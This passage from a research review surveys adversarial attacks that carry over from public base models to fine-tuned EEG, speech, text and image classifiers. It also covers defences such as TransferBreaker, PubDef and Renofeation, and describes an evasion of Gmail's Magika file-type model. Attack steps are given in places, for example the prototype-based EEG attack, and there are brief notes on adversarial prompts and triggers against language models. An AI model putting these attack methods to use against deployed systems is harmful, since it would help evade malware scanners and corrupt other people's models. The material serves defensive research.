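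A larger budget can make up for the effect an attack loses in fine-tuning. In the invented example of a head with a margin of 1.5, fine-tuning reduced the attack's effect on the margin from 2 to 0.9, too little to flip the label. If doubling the budget doubled the effect, the margin would fall by 1.8 and the label would flip, so the attack would survive fine-tuning despite losing more than half of its effect.

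Pulfer and colleagues varied the perturbation budget only when the attacker had the target's exact encoder. Their target was PaliGemma, which joins a vision encoder to a language model and answers questions about images. The smallest budget did about half as much damage as the largest on questions that needed more than a number or a yes or no, and more than three quarters as much on captions. A small perturbation is therefore enough when the weights match exactly, but these results don't show how large it must be after fine-tuning.

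Larger budgets also help surrogates that share no weights with the target. At a budget of 2.6 levels, Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks seldom transferred between backbones, with no clear pattern among those that did. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same model family, but not consistently. Hu and colleagues allowed 8 levels at every pixel and a longer search, and their attacks regularly transferred between encoders. An attack that survives full fine-tuning at a large budget may therefore be exploiting weaknesses that many models share. Researchers could test this by attacking one fully tuned model at several budgets, using its own base and an equally good unrelated backbone as surrogates, and checking at which budgets the base still has an advantage.

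## Does the same inheritance appear in speech, brain-signal and text models?

Most research on attacks through a base model uses images, but developers also fine-tune published models for speech, text and electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Sound and EEG recordings are series of numbers, so an attacker can adjust them slightly along a gradient, as with pixels. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so the attacker has to alter characters, replace words or rephrase sentences.

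### Brain signals: class averages in place of the head

The zero-query attack that Cong and colleagues designed for EEG models, SW-ProxyCE, uses a few labelled recordings to make up for the missing private head:

1. It runs 20 recordings of each class through the encoder and averages their features. The average for class c is its prototype, p_c.
2. For the recording under attack, x, it computes the cosine similarity between the recording's features and each prototype. These similarities, s_c(x), serve as class scores.
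3. It computes the usual classification loss from them, −log(exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c)), where y is the correct class and the sum covers all the classes.
4. It takes one FGSM step that raises this loss. The budget is 0.1, on a scale where each electrode's signal has a standard deviation of 1.

If the private head was trained on similar recordings, it has to separate the same groups of features. So moving a recording away from its own prototype and towards the others is likely to move it across the head's decision boundary too.

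Twenty recordings give only a rough average, especially for features that vary a lot within a class. In an invented example, the prototypes of two classes differ by 2 on each of two features. The standard deviation within a class is 10 for the first feature and 1 for the second. An average of 20 recordings is typically off by about 2.2 on the first feature, so the difference of 2 on that feature could easily be due to chance. Whitening divides each feature by its standard deviation, which shrinks the first difference to 0.2 and leaves the second at 2.

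The standard deviations are estimated from few recordings, so a feature that happens to vary little in the sample would get far too much weight. The attack therefore moves each variance 40% of the way towards the average variance. In the example, this changes the variances from 100 and 1 to about 80 and 21, so the second feature counts about twice as much as the first instead of ten times. The real method does this for combinations of features, not single ones.

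Cong and colleagues tested these steps on six private models that recognise which movement a person is imagining. Prototypes alone lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 13.7 percentage points, ordinary whitening by 13.6, and adjusted whitening by 20.1.

Much of this gain may not come from rescaling. When the attack replaces each variance with the average variance, it scales every direction equally, so whitening only subtracts the average features and ignores directions in which recordings of the same class don't vary. This version still lowered balanced accuracy by 17.8 points.

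### How much the private EEG models lost

The main experiments covered three tasks: recognising four imagined movements, recognising three emotions in people watching films, and detecting seizures. Cong and colleagues built private models from three general-purpose encoders, by linear probing and by full fine-tuning. They tested each model either on a person absent from its training data or on new recordings from people in that data.

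Across these 36 combinations, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 points, compared with 5.9 for feature displacement, which uses no labels. The attack's average was 31.8 points for linear probes and 14.0 for fully fine-tuned models. Using a single step would disadvantage feature displacement, because it has no gradient to follow at the clean input.

The table averages the results over the three encoders. Each pair of figures gives balanced accuracy before and after the attack.

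| Task | Guessing | People tested | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 25% | New | 44.9% → 17.5% | 53.6% → 40.8% |
| Imagined movement | 25% | Same | 52.1% → 4.9% | 52.1% → 26.5% |
| Emotion | 33% | New | 50.5% → 31.0% | 53.8% → 47.0% |
| Emotion | 33% | Same | 67.7% → 27.3% | 82.2% → 60.5% |
| Seizures | 50% | New | 58.3% → 24.0% | 62.1% → 54.9% |
| Seizures | 50% | Same | 70.4% → 48.4% | 77.1% → 67.1% |

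Several of these models performed poorly even before the attack. One linear probe for seizures reached only 54.0% balanced accuracy on new people, barely better than guessing. An unreliable model may change many of its answers after a small disturbance, whether or not the disturbance exploits a weakness in the base model. Random noise of the same size as the attack lowered one emotion model's score from 78.3% to 61.0%, although noise had little effect on average.

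The linear-probing results are still convincing because the attack pushed average accuracy below chance in every row. Noise that only hid the signal would leave accuracy near chance, so the attack must have steered the models towards wrong answers. The evidence is weaker for the fully fine-tuned models, which stayed above chance in every row.

The attacker's labelled recordings also came from the same datasets as the private models' training data, though the two sets didn't overlap. When the test used the same people, the attacker had labelled recordings of those people's brain activity, which few real attackers could get. Fully fine-tuned models lost an average of 19.1 points of accuracy in that test and 8.9 points on new people, though their accuracy before the attack was also higher on people in their training data.

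In a harder test, the attacker's recordings came from one person in a different dataset of imagined movements, made with different equipment. The attack lowered the six private models' balanced accuracy by 6.6 to 32.4 points, with an average of 16.7. With recordings from the private model's own dataset, the average fall was 20.1 points for 20 recordings per class and 30.3 points for 100. The attacker had 74 recordings per class from the outside dataset, so the comparison with 20.1 points understates how much the attack weakens when the recordings come from another dataset.

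A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, was pretrained only for imagined movement, and private models built on it lost 44 to 60 points. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pretraining gives the attacker more useful features. Displacement also lowered balanced accuracy by 19 to 39 points on this encoder, so its poor average elsewhere doesn't show that an attack always needs labels.

Every attack in the main experiments used the private model's own encoder. The experiments therefore show that a public encoder is useful to an attacker, but not whether a different encoder would have worked as well. Research on speech includes that comparison.

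### Speech encoders with nearly the same architecture

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, attacked private models built on two public speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both are self-supervised encoders that learn by predicting hidden parts of speech recordings. The researchers froze each encoder and trained small models on top of it for nine tasks. The attacker shifted the encoder's features, averaged over its layers, without knowing the task.

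Each attack used either the target's own encoder or the other one. The table shows three of the tasks. Without an attack, the models made no errors on these test recordings.

| Task and measure | Target's encoder | Attack on own encoder | Attack on other encoder | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error | wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Transcription, word error | HuBERT | 26.8% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
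| Speaker's intent, accuracy | wav2vec 2.0 | 55.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Speaker's intent, accuracy | HuBERT | 69.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Speaker's identity, accuracy | wav2vec 2.0 | 81.3% | 87.7% | 97.7% |
| Speaker's identity, accuracy | HuBERT | 76.3% | 93.7% | 98.7% |

The attack on the target's own encoder did far more damage in most cases than the attack on the other encoder. The two encoders differ only slightly in architecture, so the gap must come mostly from their weights and how they were trained. This is better evidence for inheritance than most of the image experiments provide. But the encoders stayed frozen, which favours the attacker, and each run used only 100 recordings.

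### Why self-supervised pretraining helps targeted attacks

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied a more demanding attack, in which the attacker chooses the sentence the speech recogniser will output. Earlier research had found that such attacks didn't transfer between large speech recognisers, even those trained with identical settings.

The researchers attacked 85 short recordings, using wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together as surrogates and a third model to decide when to stop. The original speech had about 1,000 times the power of the added noise. They ran the altered recordings through 12 other public models and compared each transcript with the sentence the attack was meant to produce. A success rate of 50% means the model got about half the words of that sentence right, not that half the attacks produced all of it.

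| Other models tested | Number | Attacker's words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on audiobook collections like the surrogates' | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or additional speech | 2 | 20–22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

The attack completely removed the original sentence from the output of all eight self-supervised models. More noise raised the targeted success rate for most of these models but lowered it for the four models outside this group, so a weak attack alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

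These models differ in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with different amounts of pretraining. All five versions in the next table learned transcription from the same 960 hours of labelled speech. The table shows how closely each transcript matches the attacker's sentence, character by character. Two unrelated sentences score roughly 15% to 20%, so the researchers count only higher rates as partial success. The attack is white-box where the surrogate and target are the same model.

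| Target (size, hours of pretraining) | Surrogate: base, 960 | Large, 960 | Large, 60,000 | Base, none | Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 | 96.4% | 47.1% | 44.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Large, 960 | 44.6% | 67.0% | 37.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Large, 60,000 | 29.2% | 25.2% | 97.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Base, none | 7.8% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 99.6% | 19.1% |
| Large, none | 8.1% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 22.9% | 99.9% |

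Targeted attacks transferred clearly only when both the surrogate and the target had self-supervised pretraining. The models without it were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% to 11%, compared with 2% to 3% for the pretrained ones. To check whether accuracy explained the result, Olivier and colleagues attacked a pretrained model fine-tuned on only 10 hours of labelled speech, with an 11.1% error rate. Attacks from the two large pretrained surrogates had a success rate of about 43% on this model, so its low accuracy didn't prevent transfer.

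Their explanation builds on Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features. To produce a whole chosen sentence, an attack must control many features at once, and it transfers only if the target uses most of the same ones. Speech contains more information than transcription needs, so two recognisers trained from scratch can rely on different parts of it. A model pretrained to predict hidden stretches of speech must learn much more of what is in the recording, so separately pretrained models should have more features in common.

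Two experiments support the first part of this explanation. On CIFAR-10 images, Olivier and colleagues specified the target's top answer and its second, third and later choices. As they specified more choices, the match between the target's choices and the attacker's fell from above 30% to about 10%, which is chance level, while white-box success stayed above 95%. They also made an easier speech attack, which only had to add "But" to the start of the transcript. It transferred 18% of the time between small recognisers that shared no pretraining and differed only in their seed. They didn't measure whether pretrained models share more features, so that part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

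### Speech models fine-tuned from the same weights

Shared features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately pretrained models, but that transfer doesn't show what shared weights add. Olivier and colleagues' full results include pairs of models that share pretrained weights, though they left these pairs out of their conclusions about transfer. They fine-tuned or obtained four speech recognisers that started from the same wav2vec 2.0 base and were trained on between 1 and 960 hours of labelled speech. The table compares attacks on these four models with attacks on two others that were pretrained on the same speech but have different pretrained weights.

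| Surrogate's labelled speech | Same pretrained weights | Data2Vec, same size | Larger wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 42.6–81.4% | 37.9% | 44.6% |
| 100 hours | 78.8–87.9% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 10 hours | 64.1–81.2% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 hour | 53.4–72.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The lowest figure in the first row, 42.6%, may be a copying error, because the same number appears as the success rate by word. The other two targets in that cell had rates of 69.3% and 81.4%.

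Sharing pretrained weights helped attacks most when the surrogate was fine-tuned on little labelled speech. Attacks made on a surrogate fine-tuned on one hour of speech caused each model with the same pretrained weights to output more than half the characters of the attacker's sentence, but had almost no targeted effect on the other two models. An attacker could therefore download a pretrained model, fine-tune it on an hour of transcribed speech and use it to make attacks that work much better against private models built from the same weights than against others.

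This surrogate's word-level success rate on its relatives was only 18% to 30%, so most transcripts would still differ noticeably from the attacker's sentence. The compared models differ in pretraining method or size as well as in weights. Even so, the gap is large, and it appears in models that fine-tuning had changed throughout.

### Text classifiers: easy to fool, but was it inherited?

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, used six methods to attack 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The methods changed characters, replaced words with synonyms or rewrote sentences, and their average success rate was 52.7%. The researchers report that fine-tuning raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points across ten pairs in which one classifier had been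 fine-tuned from the other. The rate rose in all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture and fell in the two based on Electra, which is pretrained to spot replaced words.

These figures measure how easy each classifier is to fool, not whether an attack on the first model works on the second. A fine-tuned classifier could become easier to fool because training gave it new weaknesses, or it could inherit every weakness of its base without becoming any easier to fool.

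The figures may not even measure ease of attack well. Qin and colleagues count any wrong answer to an altered text as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. The texts were film and product reviews, mostly in English, but several of the classifiers were trained for other tasks. The two largest increases came from pairs where the language or task changed: an English hate-speech model adapted to detect harassment in Spanish, and a financial-sentiment model adapted to sort text by environmental, social and governance topics. It is unclear how the topic classifier should label a film review.

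A separate test comes closer to measuring transfer. Texts that worked against the first model in a pair also worked against the second 78.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for texts in general. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 71.3%.) Qin and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that vulnerability passes along the chain, but some texts may be hard for every model.

A pattern close to the one Qin and colleagues found could arise without inheritance if some altered texts are more likely than others to fool any model. For example, if half of the texts fooled any model 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, two models with nothing in common would each misclassify 60% of the texts. Both would misclassify 45%, so the second would be wrong on 75% of the texts that fooled the first. To rule out this explanation, Qin and colleagues would have to test the same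 texts on classifiers built from an unrelated base model.

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for short pieces of text, called triggers, that would disrupt a pretrained language model's predictions when added to any input. The triggers also misled classifiers made by prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model classifies a text by filling in a missing word. They didn't work on conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, which typically have a new final layer. Prompt-based classifiers keep using the pretrained model's ability to predict words, which may be why the triggers still worked on them. However, the triggers also transferred well between different language models, so their success on a fine-tuned classifier doesn't require the same pretrained weights.

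Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that adversarial prompts transferred better to a fine-tuned large language model when they were made on the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from than when they were made on unrelated pretrained models.

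## Which ways of training reduce attacks that come through the base model?

An attacker can download the same open-weight base model that a developer builds on, and is likely to use it as a surrogate. The developer can therefore compute the likely attack in advance and train the private model to withstand it. The developer could also discard the inherited weights and have the private model learn only from the base's features, or start from a base that already resists attacks.

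### Attacking the base during training

In standard adversarial fine-tuning, the developer generates adversarial training examples against the private model. This prepares the model for a white-box attacker, and it also reduced the damage from Ban and Dong's universal patterns. *TransferBreaker* argues that this defence is too broad when the attacker has access only to the base model, and proposes generating the examples against the base model instead.

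The first-order account of transfer explains the difference. Write g for the base's gradient and h for the private model's. Standard adversarial fine-tuning adds roughly ε times the L1 norm of h to the training loss, so it tries to shrink the model's response to every possible change. Training on examples made on the base adds only

ε · sign(g) · h

which is what the base's attack gains on the private model.

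In the earlier invented example, the base's gradient was (3, −1, 2) and the attacker's step was (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Suppose training changes the private model's gradient to (1, 2, 1). The same step now changes the private model's loss by 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0. A white-box attacker could still raise the loss by 0.4 with a different step. This kind of training places a weaker requirement on the model, but it protects against fewer attackers.

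### Speech recognisers attacked through their public base

*TransferBreaker* tested the idea on four public speech recognisers: two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. It fine-tuned each one on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attacker used 50 PGD steps on the public model to find noise that made its transcript as wrong as possible, with the noise limited to about 1/500 of the speech's power.

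The table gives word error rates before and after the attack, averaged over the four models. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 10.1% → 81.3% | 13.4% → 34.7% | 12.8% → 21.8% |
| Portuguese | 14.8% → 91.8% | 18.4% → 41.2% | 17.0% → 24.2% |
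| Arabic | 24.3% → 104.6% | 29.0% → 52.6% | 26.9% → 37.6% |
| Average | 16.4% → 92.6% | 20.3% → 42.8% | 18.9% → 27.8% |

The attack made ordinary fine-tuned models almost useless. Whisper sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching, which would give a reader no sign of an error.

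Noise alone can't explain the damage, because in a separate test on Polish, background chatter with about 16 times the power of the adversarial noise raised the error of ordinary fine-tuned models by only 3 to 10 points. The researchers describe the attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one, but their white-box tests cover only models with some form of adversarial training. They didn't attack the fine-tuned models through an unrelated speech recogniser, so the results don't show how much the shared weights contributed.

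More fine-tuning data barely helped against the attacks. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested them at intervals. Error on clean audio fell steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the error under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%.

They conclude that the weakness is fundamental and doesn't come from a shortage of data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one language and a single pass through the recordings, especially as they don't report how far the weights moved. But a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on a large private dataset will protect a model from attacks made using its base model. Their result differs from Pulfer and colleagues' image experiments, where full fine-tuning on ImageNet stopped most attacks.

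### The three parts of the defence

TransferBreaker minimises

ℓ(f′(x + δ), y) × 4 + ℓ(f′(x), y) + 2.5 × ‖φ′(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² / d

Here ℓ is the usual transcription loss, f′ is the private model, φ′ and φ are the private and public encoders, and d is the number of features. The first two terms train the model to transcribe both attacked and clean speech. The third penalizes how far the features of attacked speech move from the base model's features for the clean recording.

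For each perturbation δ, the developer chooses at random, with equal probability, between attacking the base model alone and attacking it together with the private model. The joint attack mixes the two models' gradients over ten steps, and the private model's share rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. This should favour perturbations that work on both models over those that exploit a peculiarity of one.

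The feature penalty combines two quantities from the earlier account of fine-tuning:

φ′(x + δ) − φ(x) = [φ′(x + δ) − φ′(x)] + r(x)

The bracketed part is how far the attack shifts the private model's features, and r(x) is how far fine-tuning has moved the clean ones. The penalty discourages both. An alternative penalty compares the attacked features with the private model's own clean features, which leaves out the drift r(x). On Polish, Whisper Medium's error under attack was 28.4% without a penalty, 26.6% with this alternative and 24.2% with the base model's features as the reference.

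The next table shows what each part contributes, averaged over three of the models in Polish and Portuguese. The last column gives the error when the attacker trains a surrogate instead of attacking the base model.

| Training | No attack | Attack made on the base | Attack made on a trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | Not reported |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
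| Base-made examples | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base-made examples, feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Base-made examples, mixed gradients | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three parts | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training on adversarial examples made on the base model accounts for nearly all the protection against attacks made on that model. The full method protects slightly less well against these attacks than training on those examples alone. Training for longer with the standard method doesn't give the same protection. On Polish, doubling the standard method's training from four epochs to eight lowered Whisper Medium's error under attack from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four epochs with examples made on the base model gave 22.4%.

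The mixed gradients matter when the attacker doesn't use the base directly.

### When the attacker copies the defence

An attacker who knows how the developer trained the model can use the same method to train a surrogate. In this test, the attacker started from the same public base but trained on audiobooks instead of the private recordings.

The attack raised the error to between 48.6% and 62.8% in models trained only on base-made examples, and to between 37.2% and 48.9% in models trained with the full method. The simpler defence therefore loses much of its value once the attacker adapts, as the three-pixel example suggests it would. The full method works better, but its models still get more than a third of the words wrong.

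The full method is also hardly better than standard adversarial fine-tuning against this attacker, with an average error of 43.1% compared with 45.0%. The results have no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, so the gap of about two points could be chance. The method's clearer advantages are its lower error on clean speech and its resistance to attacks made on the base model.

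The researchers then varied how much the attacker knew. The figures below are averages for Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, all trained with the full method. Without an attack, the models' average error was 17.0%.

| What the attacker uses | Word error |
|---|---|
| The public base | 25.9% |
| A surrogate trained by the same method on audiobooks | 44.6% |
| A surrogate trained by the same method on the target's data, with another seed | 49.1% |
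| The target's own weights | 57.8% |

Copying the training method added nearly 19 points, and having the private data as well added fewer than 5 more. Keeping the data secret therefore gave these models little protection, although the audiobooks were in the target's language. Both surrogates also started from the same pretrained weights as the target, whereas Katzir and Elovici trained their image classifiers from random weights with different seeds.

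A white-box attack, which uses the target's own weights, still did nearly 9 points more damage than an attack built on a surrogate trained with the same data, method and starting weights. So differences that arise during training give even these closely matched models some weak points they don't share. Under the white-box attack, the full method and standard adversarial fine-tuning scored within 0.6 points of each other in every test.

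A defence can look strong because its designers tested it with a weak attack. To check for this, the researchers tried seven other attacks computed on the base model, including some designed to transfer. The largest gain over their main attack was 3.6 points. Combining six checkpoints from the training of one surrogate raised the error by about 2 points. Checkpoints from one run are similar, so this is a weak version of an ensemble. Ensembles of separately trained surrogates greatly improved attacks on image classifiers, and an attacker with several such surrogates might do more damage here too.

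### Training against many public models

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same advantage when the attacker can choose among many public models. These are classifiers that other people trained for the same task, not models that the one under attack was fine-tuned from. They share its labels and often its training images, but the experiments don't examine shared weights.

One study treats the choice of surrogate as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender tries to keep accuracy as high as possible. In a simple version with four public models and one attack method, PGD, the defender trains one classifier against each public model and picks among them at random. If both sides play optimally, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%.

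Training one classifier against all four attacks works much better, with accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% depending on which public model the attacker uses. No efficient method is known for finding the best strategies in this version, so the researchers use a rule of thumb. They sort public models into four groups by training: ordinary training, adversarial training with a max-norm budget, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget, and training to withstand corruptions such as blur. The defender trains against one model from each group. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had too few public models with Euclidean adversarial training, so the defender used three groups for those datasets.

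They tested each defended classifier against 264 attacks, made by applying 11 methods to each of 24 public models. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the attack that lowered accuracy the most. The middle row is the best available adversarially trained model with the same architecture.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% → 0% | 81.5% → 0% | 80.4% → 0% |
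| Adversarial | 85.3% → 68.8% | 68.8% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% → 88.6% | 76.2% → 50.8% | 78.6% → 63.0% |

PubDef did well against the 264 attacks, though it was trained on at most four of them. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 1.7 percentage points lower against the full set than against the attacks it had trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that attacks from different public models lie close together, so training on a few of them is enough to cover the rest.

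The choice of models still matters. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 88.6% to 56.9%, and choosing one model at random from each group gave 77.3% on average. The rule also depends on an advantage that a defender wouldn't always have. After picking the first set, the researchers tested attacks from every public model and swapped in a stronger model if they found one. They made one such swap for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, so the models outside the training set weren't entirely unseen.

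PubDef's larger weakness is its assumption that the attacker can't train a model. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money and data could train a private surrogate and perhaps get past the defence. The speech experiments give reason to expect this, because training only on examples made with the base model failed in much the same way. PubDef's accuracy also fell to 0% under a white-box attack.

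PubDef is also vulnerable to attackers who can send many queries. With 1,000 queries per image, an attack cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding a little random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 75.6% but lowered its clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Starting again from random weights

Both defences described so far train a model to resist attacks built using a known surrogate. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) instead tries to make the private model less like its base model.

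They first attacked ResNet-18 classifiers for dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The attack adapts Rezaei and Liu's method to work within a perturbation budget. That method drives one of the base model's features to an extreme value. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The success rate counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

| How the developer trained the classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
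|---|---|---|
| New final layer only | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty on feature drift | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Private data only, from random weights | 67.9% | 5.5% |

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 levels out of 255. The classifiers trained from random weights still recognised nearly all the images they had recognised before, so the attack had not simply ruined the images, as a change that large might. It must have exploited something that the other classifiers got from the base model.

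Training from random weights cost almost 14 points of clean accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. Renofeation tries to recover this loss by using the base as a teacher. The private model starts from random weights and learns the new task, while a second term in its loss,

Σ ‖φ′ₗ(x) − φₗ(x)‖²

encourages each layer l to produce features like the base's on the private training images. Copying too closely could bring back the base's weak points, so the method adds two sources of variation. It randomly drops a tenth of the features during training, and it averages the weights from many points late in training. Chin and colleagues report that the resulting models are about as accurate as fine-tuned ones and much more robust to this attack.

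They trained two models with the same penalty on feature drift, but started one from the base's weights and the other from random weights. The pretrained start hardly improved clean accuracy and made the model much easier to attack. Both models had learned from the base's features, so the difference came from the starting weights. The penalty makes a model agree with the base only on the training images, so the two can still respond differently to altered ones.

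The same reasoning explains why a feature penalty helped attackers here but hurt them in the speech experiments. Chin and colleagues' penalty compares the two models on clean images, so it keeps the private model close to the base without training it to resist attacks. TransferBreaker's penalty does train the private model to resist attacks, because it compares that model's features for attacked speech with the base's features for clean speech.

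Random starting weights don't guarantee safety. Lukas and colleagues found adversarial examples that fooled copies which had started from new weights and learned only from another model's labels. An attacker who knew about Renofeation could train a surrogate the same way, but Chin and colleagues assume the attacker has only the original base. Renofeation may also be hard to apply to larger models. Retraining a ResNet-18 on a few thousand photographs is feasible, but a developer with 30 hours of speech would probably struggle to rebuild Whisper from random weights, even with the original model's features as a guide.

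### Starting from a base that resists attacks

A developer can also choose a base that someone has already trained adversarially. For a frozen backbone, Nern and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attack can raise the private model's loss. With the usual classification loss and a given set of images, it is

average rise in loss ≤ 2 · L(W) · S

where L(W) is the length of the longest row in the private head, and S is the backbone's sensitivity, its average feature shift under the worst attack. The argument has two steps. A change in the features can change a class's score by at most the size of the feature shift times the length of that class's row. The loss can then rise by at most twice the largest change in any score. A version for new images from the same source adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

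The limit covers every attack within the budget, so it holds even if the attacker has the backbone's exact weights. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 classifier on a robust CIFAR-100 backbone, L(W) was 4.4 and S was 0.98, which gives a limit of about 8.6, but the loss rose by only 0.74. For Fashion-MNIST on a robust ImageNet backbone, the limit was about 213 and the loss rose by 9.4.

Because L(W) appears in the limit, Nern and colleagues recommend training the head with a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10, this cut L(W) from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. A smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because halving every weight in a linear head halves the limit without changing the predicted label of any image, attacked or not.

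S is more useful as a warning that a developer can check before training the head. On Intel Image, a collection of scene photographs, the ImageNet backbone's sensitivity (S) was 2.75, not far above its 1.27 on ImageNet. A linear probe was 91.2% accurate on clean images and 85.3% under attack, so most of the base's robustness carried over. On CIFAR-10, whose small images had to be enlarged to fit the backbone, S was 15.7 and accuracy fell from 92% to 16% under attack.

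When robustness doesn't carry over to a linear probe, further training can restore some of it. Training the head first and then the whole model gave 44.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST, both higher than full fine-tuning alone. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the same procedure gave 1.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.2% for the linear probe. These were again white-box attacks, not attacks made on the base model.

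### Clean accuracy, cost and informed attackers

The table lists the drawbacks of each defence and how well it works against an attacker who knows more than it was designed to handle. The rows come from different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Effect on clean performance | Training cost | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransferBreaker | Word error rises from 16.4% to 18.9% | 12 to 13 times ordinary fine-tuning | 43.1% word error with a copied method |
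| PubDef | Accuracy falls by 0.2 to 5.3 points | About half of adversarial training | 0% accuracy under white-box attack |
| Renofeation | Similar accuracy to fine-tuning | At least three times as many training steps | Outside its threat model |
| Linear probe on a robust base | Accuracy 3 to 23 points below full fine-tuning | Low, once the base exists | 0% to 85% accuracy under white-box attack |

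TransferBreaker is slow to train mainly because it has to attack a model ten times for every training step. One epoch of training Whisper Medium took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 2.9 for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Using both kinds of perturbation at every step, instead of choosing one at random, nearly doubled the time and lowered the error under attack by only 0.4 points. The trained model runs as fast as an undefended one.

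PubDef takes less compute because its surrogates never change, so the developer can make the adversarial examples once and reuse them. Training a speech model only on examples made with the base model should save compute in the same way. But the mixed-gradient examples, which provide most of the protection against an informed attacker, depend on the private model, so the developer has to remake them as training changes that model.

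How much clean accuracy a model loses with TransferBreaker also depends on which recordings count as clean. On Polish recordings compressed as they would be for a mobile phone call, Whisper Medium's word error rate was 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.6% with TransferBreaker. The other two models tested also made fewer errors with TransferBreaker on these recordings, so a developer who transcribes phone calls might lose no accuracy by adopting the defence.

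## How much risk does a deployer take on by building on open weights?

An attacker can exploit a public base model to harm a product only if four conditions hold. The attacker must know or guess which base the developer used, and must be able to alter the product's input. The altered input must get past anyone who would stop it, and the resulting mistake must benefit the attacker. Researchers assume all four conditions in most transfer experiments. A deployer who can rule out any one of them faces little risk from this kind of attack, even if the model is easy to fool.

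### A product that ran public weights unchanged

All four conditions held for Gmail's malware scanner, which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked with Google's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Gmail identifies an attachment's file type, then sends the attachment to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, one of the models Gmail uses to identify file types, is public. The researchers sent a few files through Gmail, saw that Gmail's version behaved like the public one, and computed the attack on their own copy.

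Changing 13 bytes of a malware file made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases. Magika reads up to 1,536 bytes of each file, so the changes affected less than 1% of a full-sized input. A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner, and the researchers showed that malware could get through the whole system this way. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

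This was the worst case for the deployer because Google hadn't fine-tuned the public model. The attacker had the target's exact weights, so the result doesn't show how well an attack would have transferred to a fine-tuned model.

### Working out which base a product uses

Attackers can sometimes guess the base model from the tools a developer is likely to have used. In 2018, Google Cloud's tutorial for building an image classifier offered one base model and froze its backbone by default. Wang, Yao and colleagues followed the tutorial to build a flower classifier, confirmed the base model from the classifier's outputs, and fooled the classifier 96.5% of the time.

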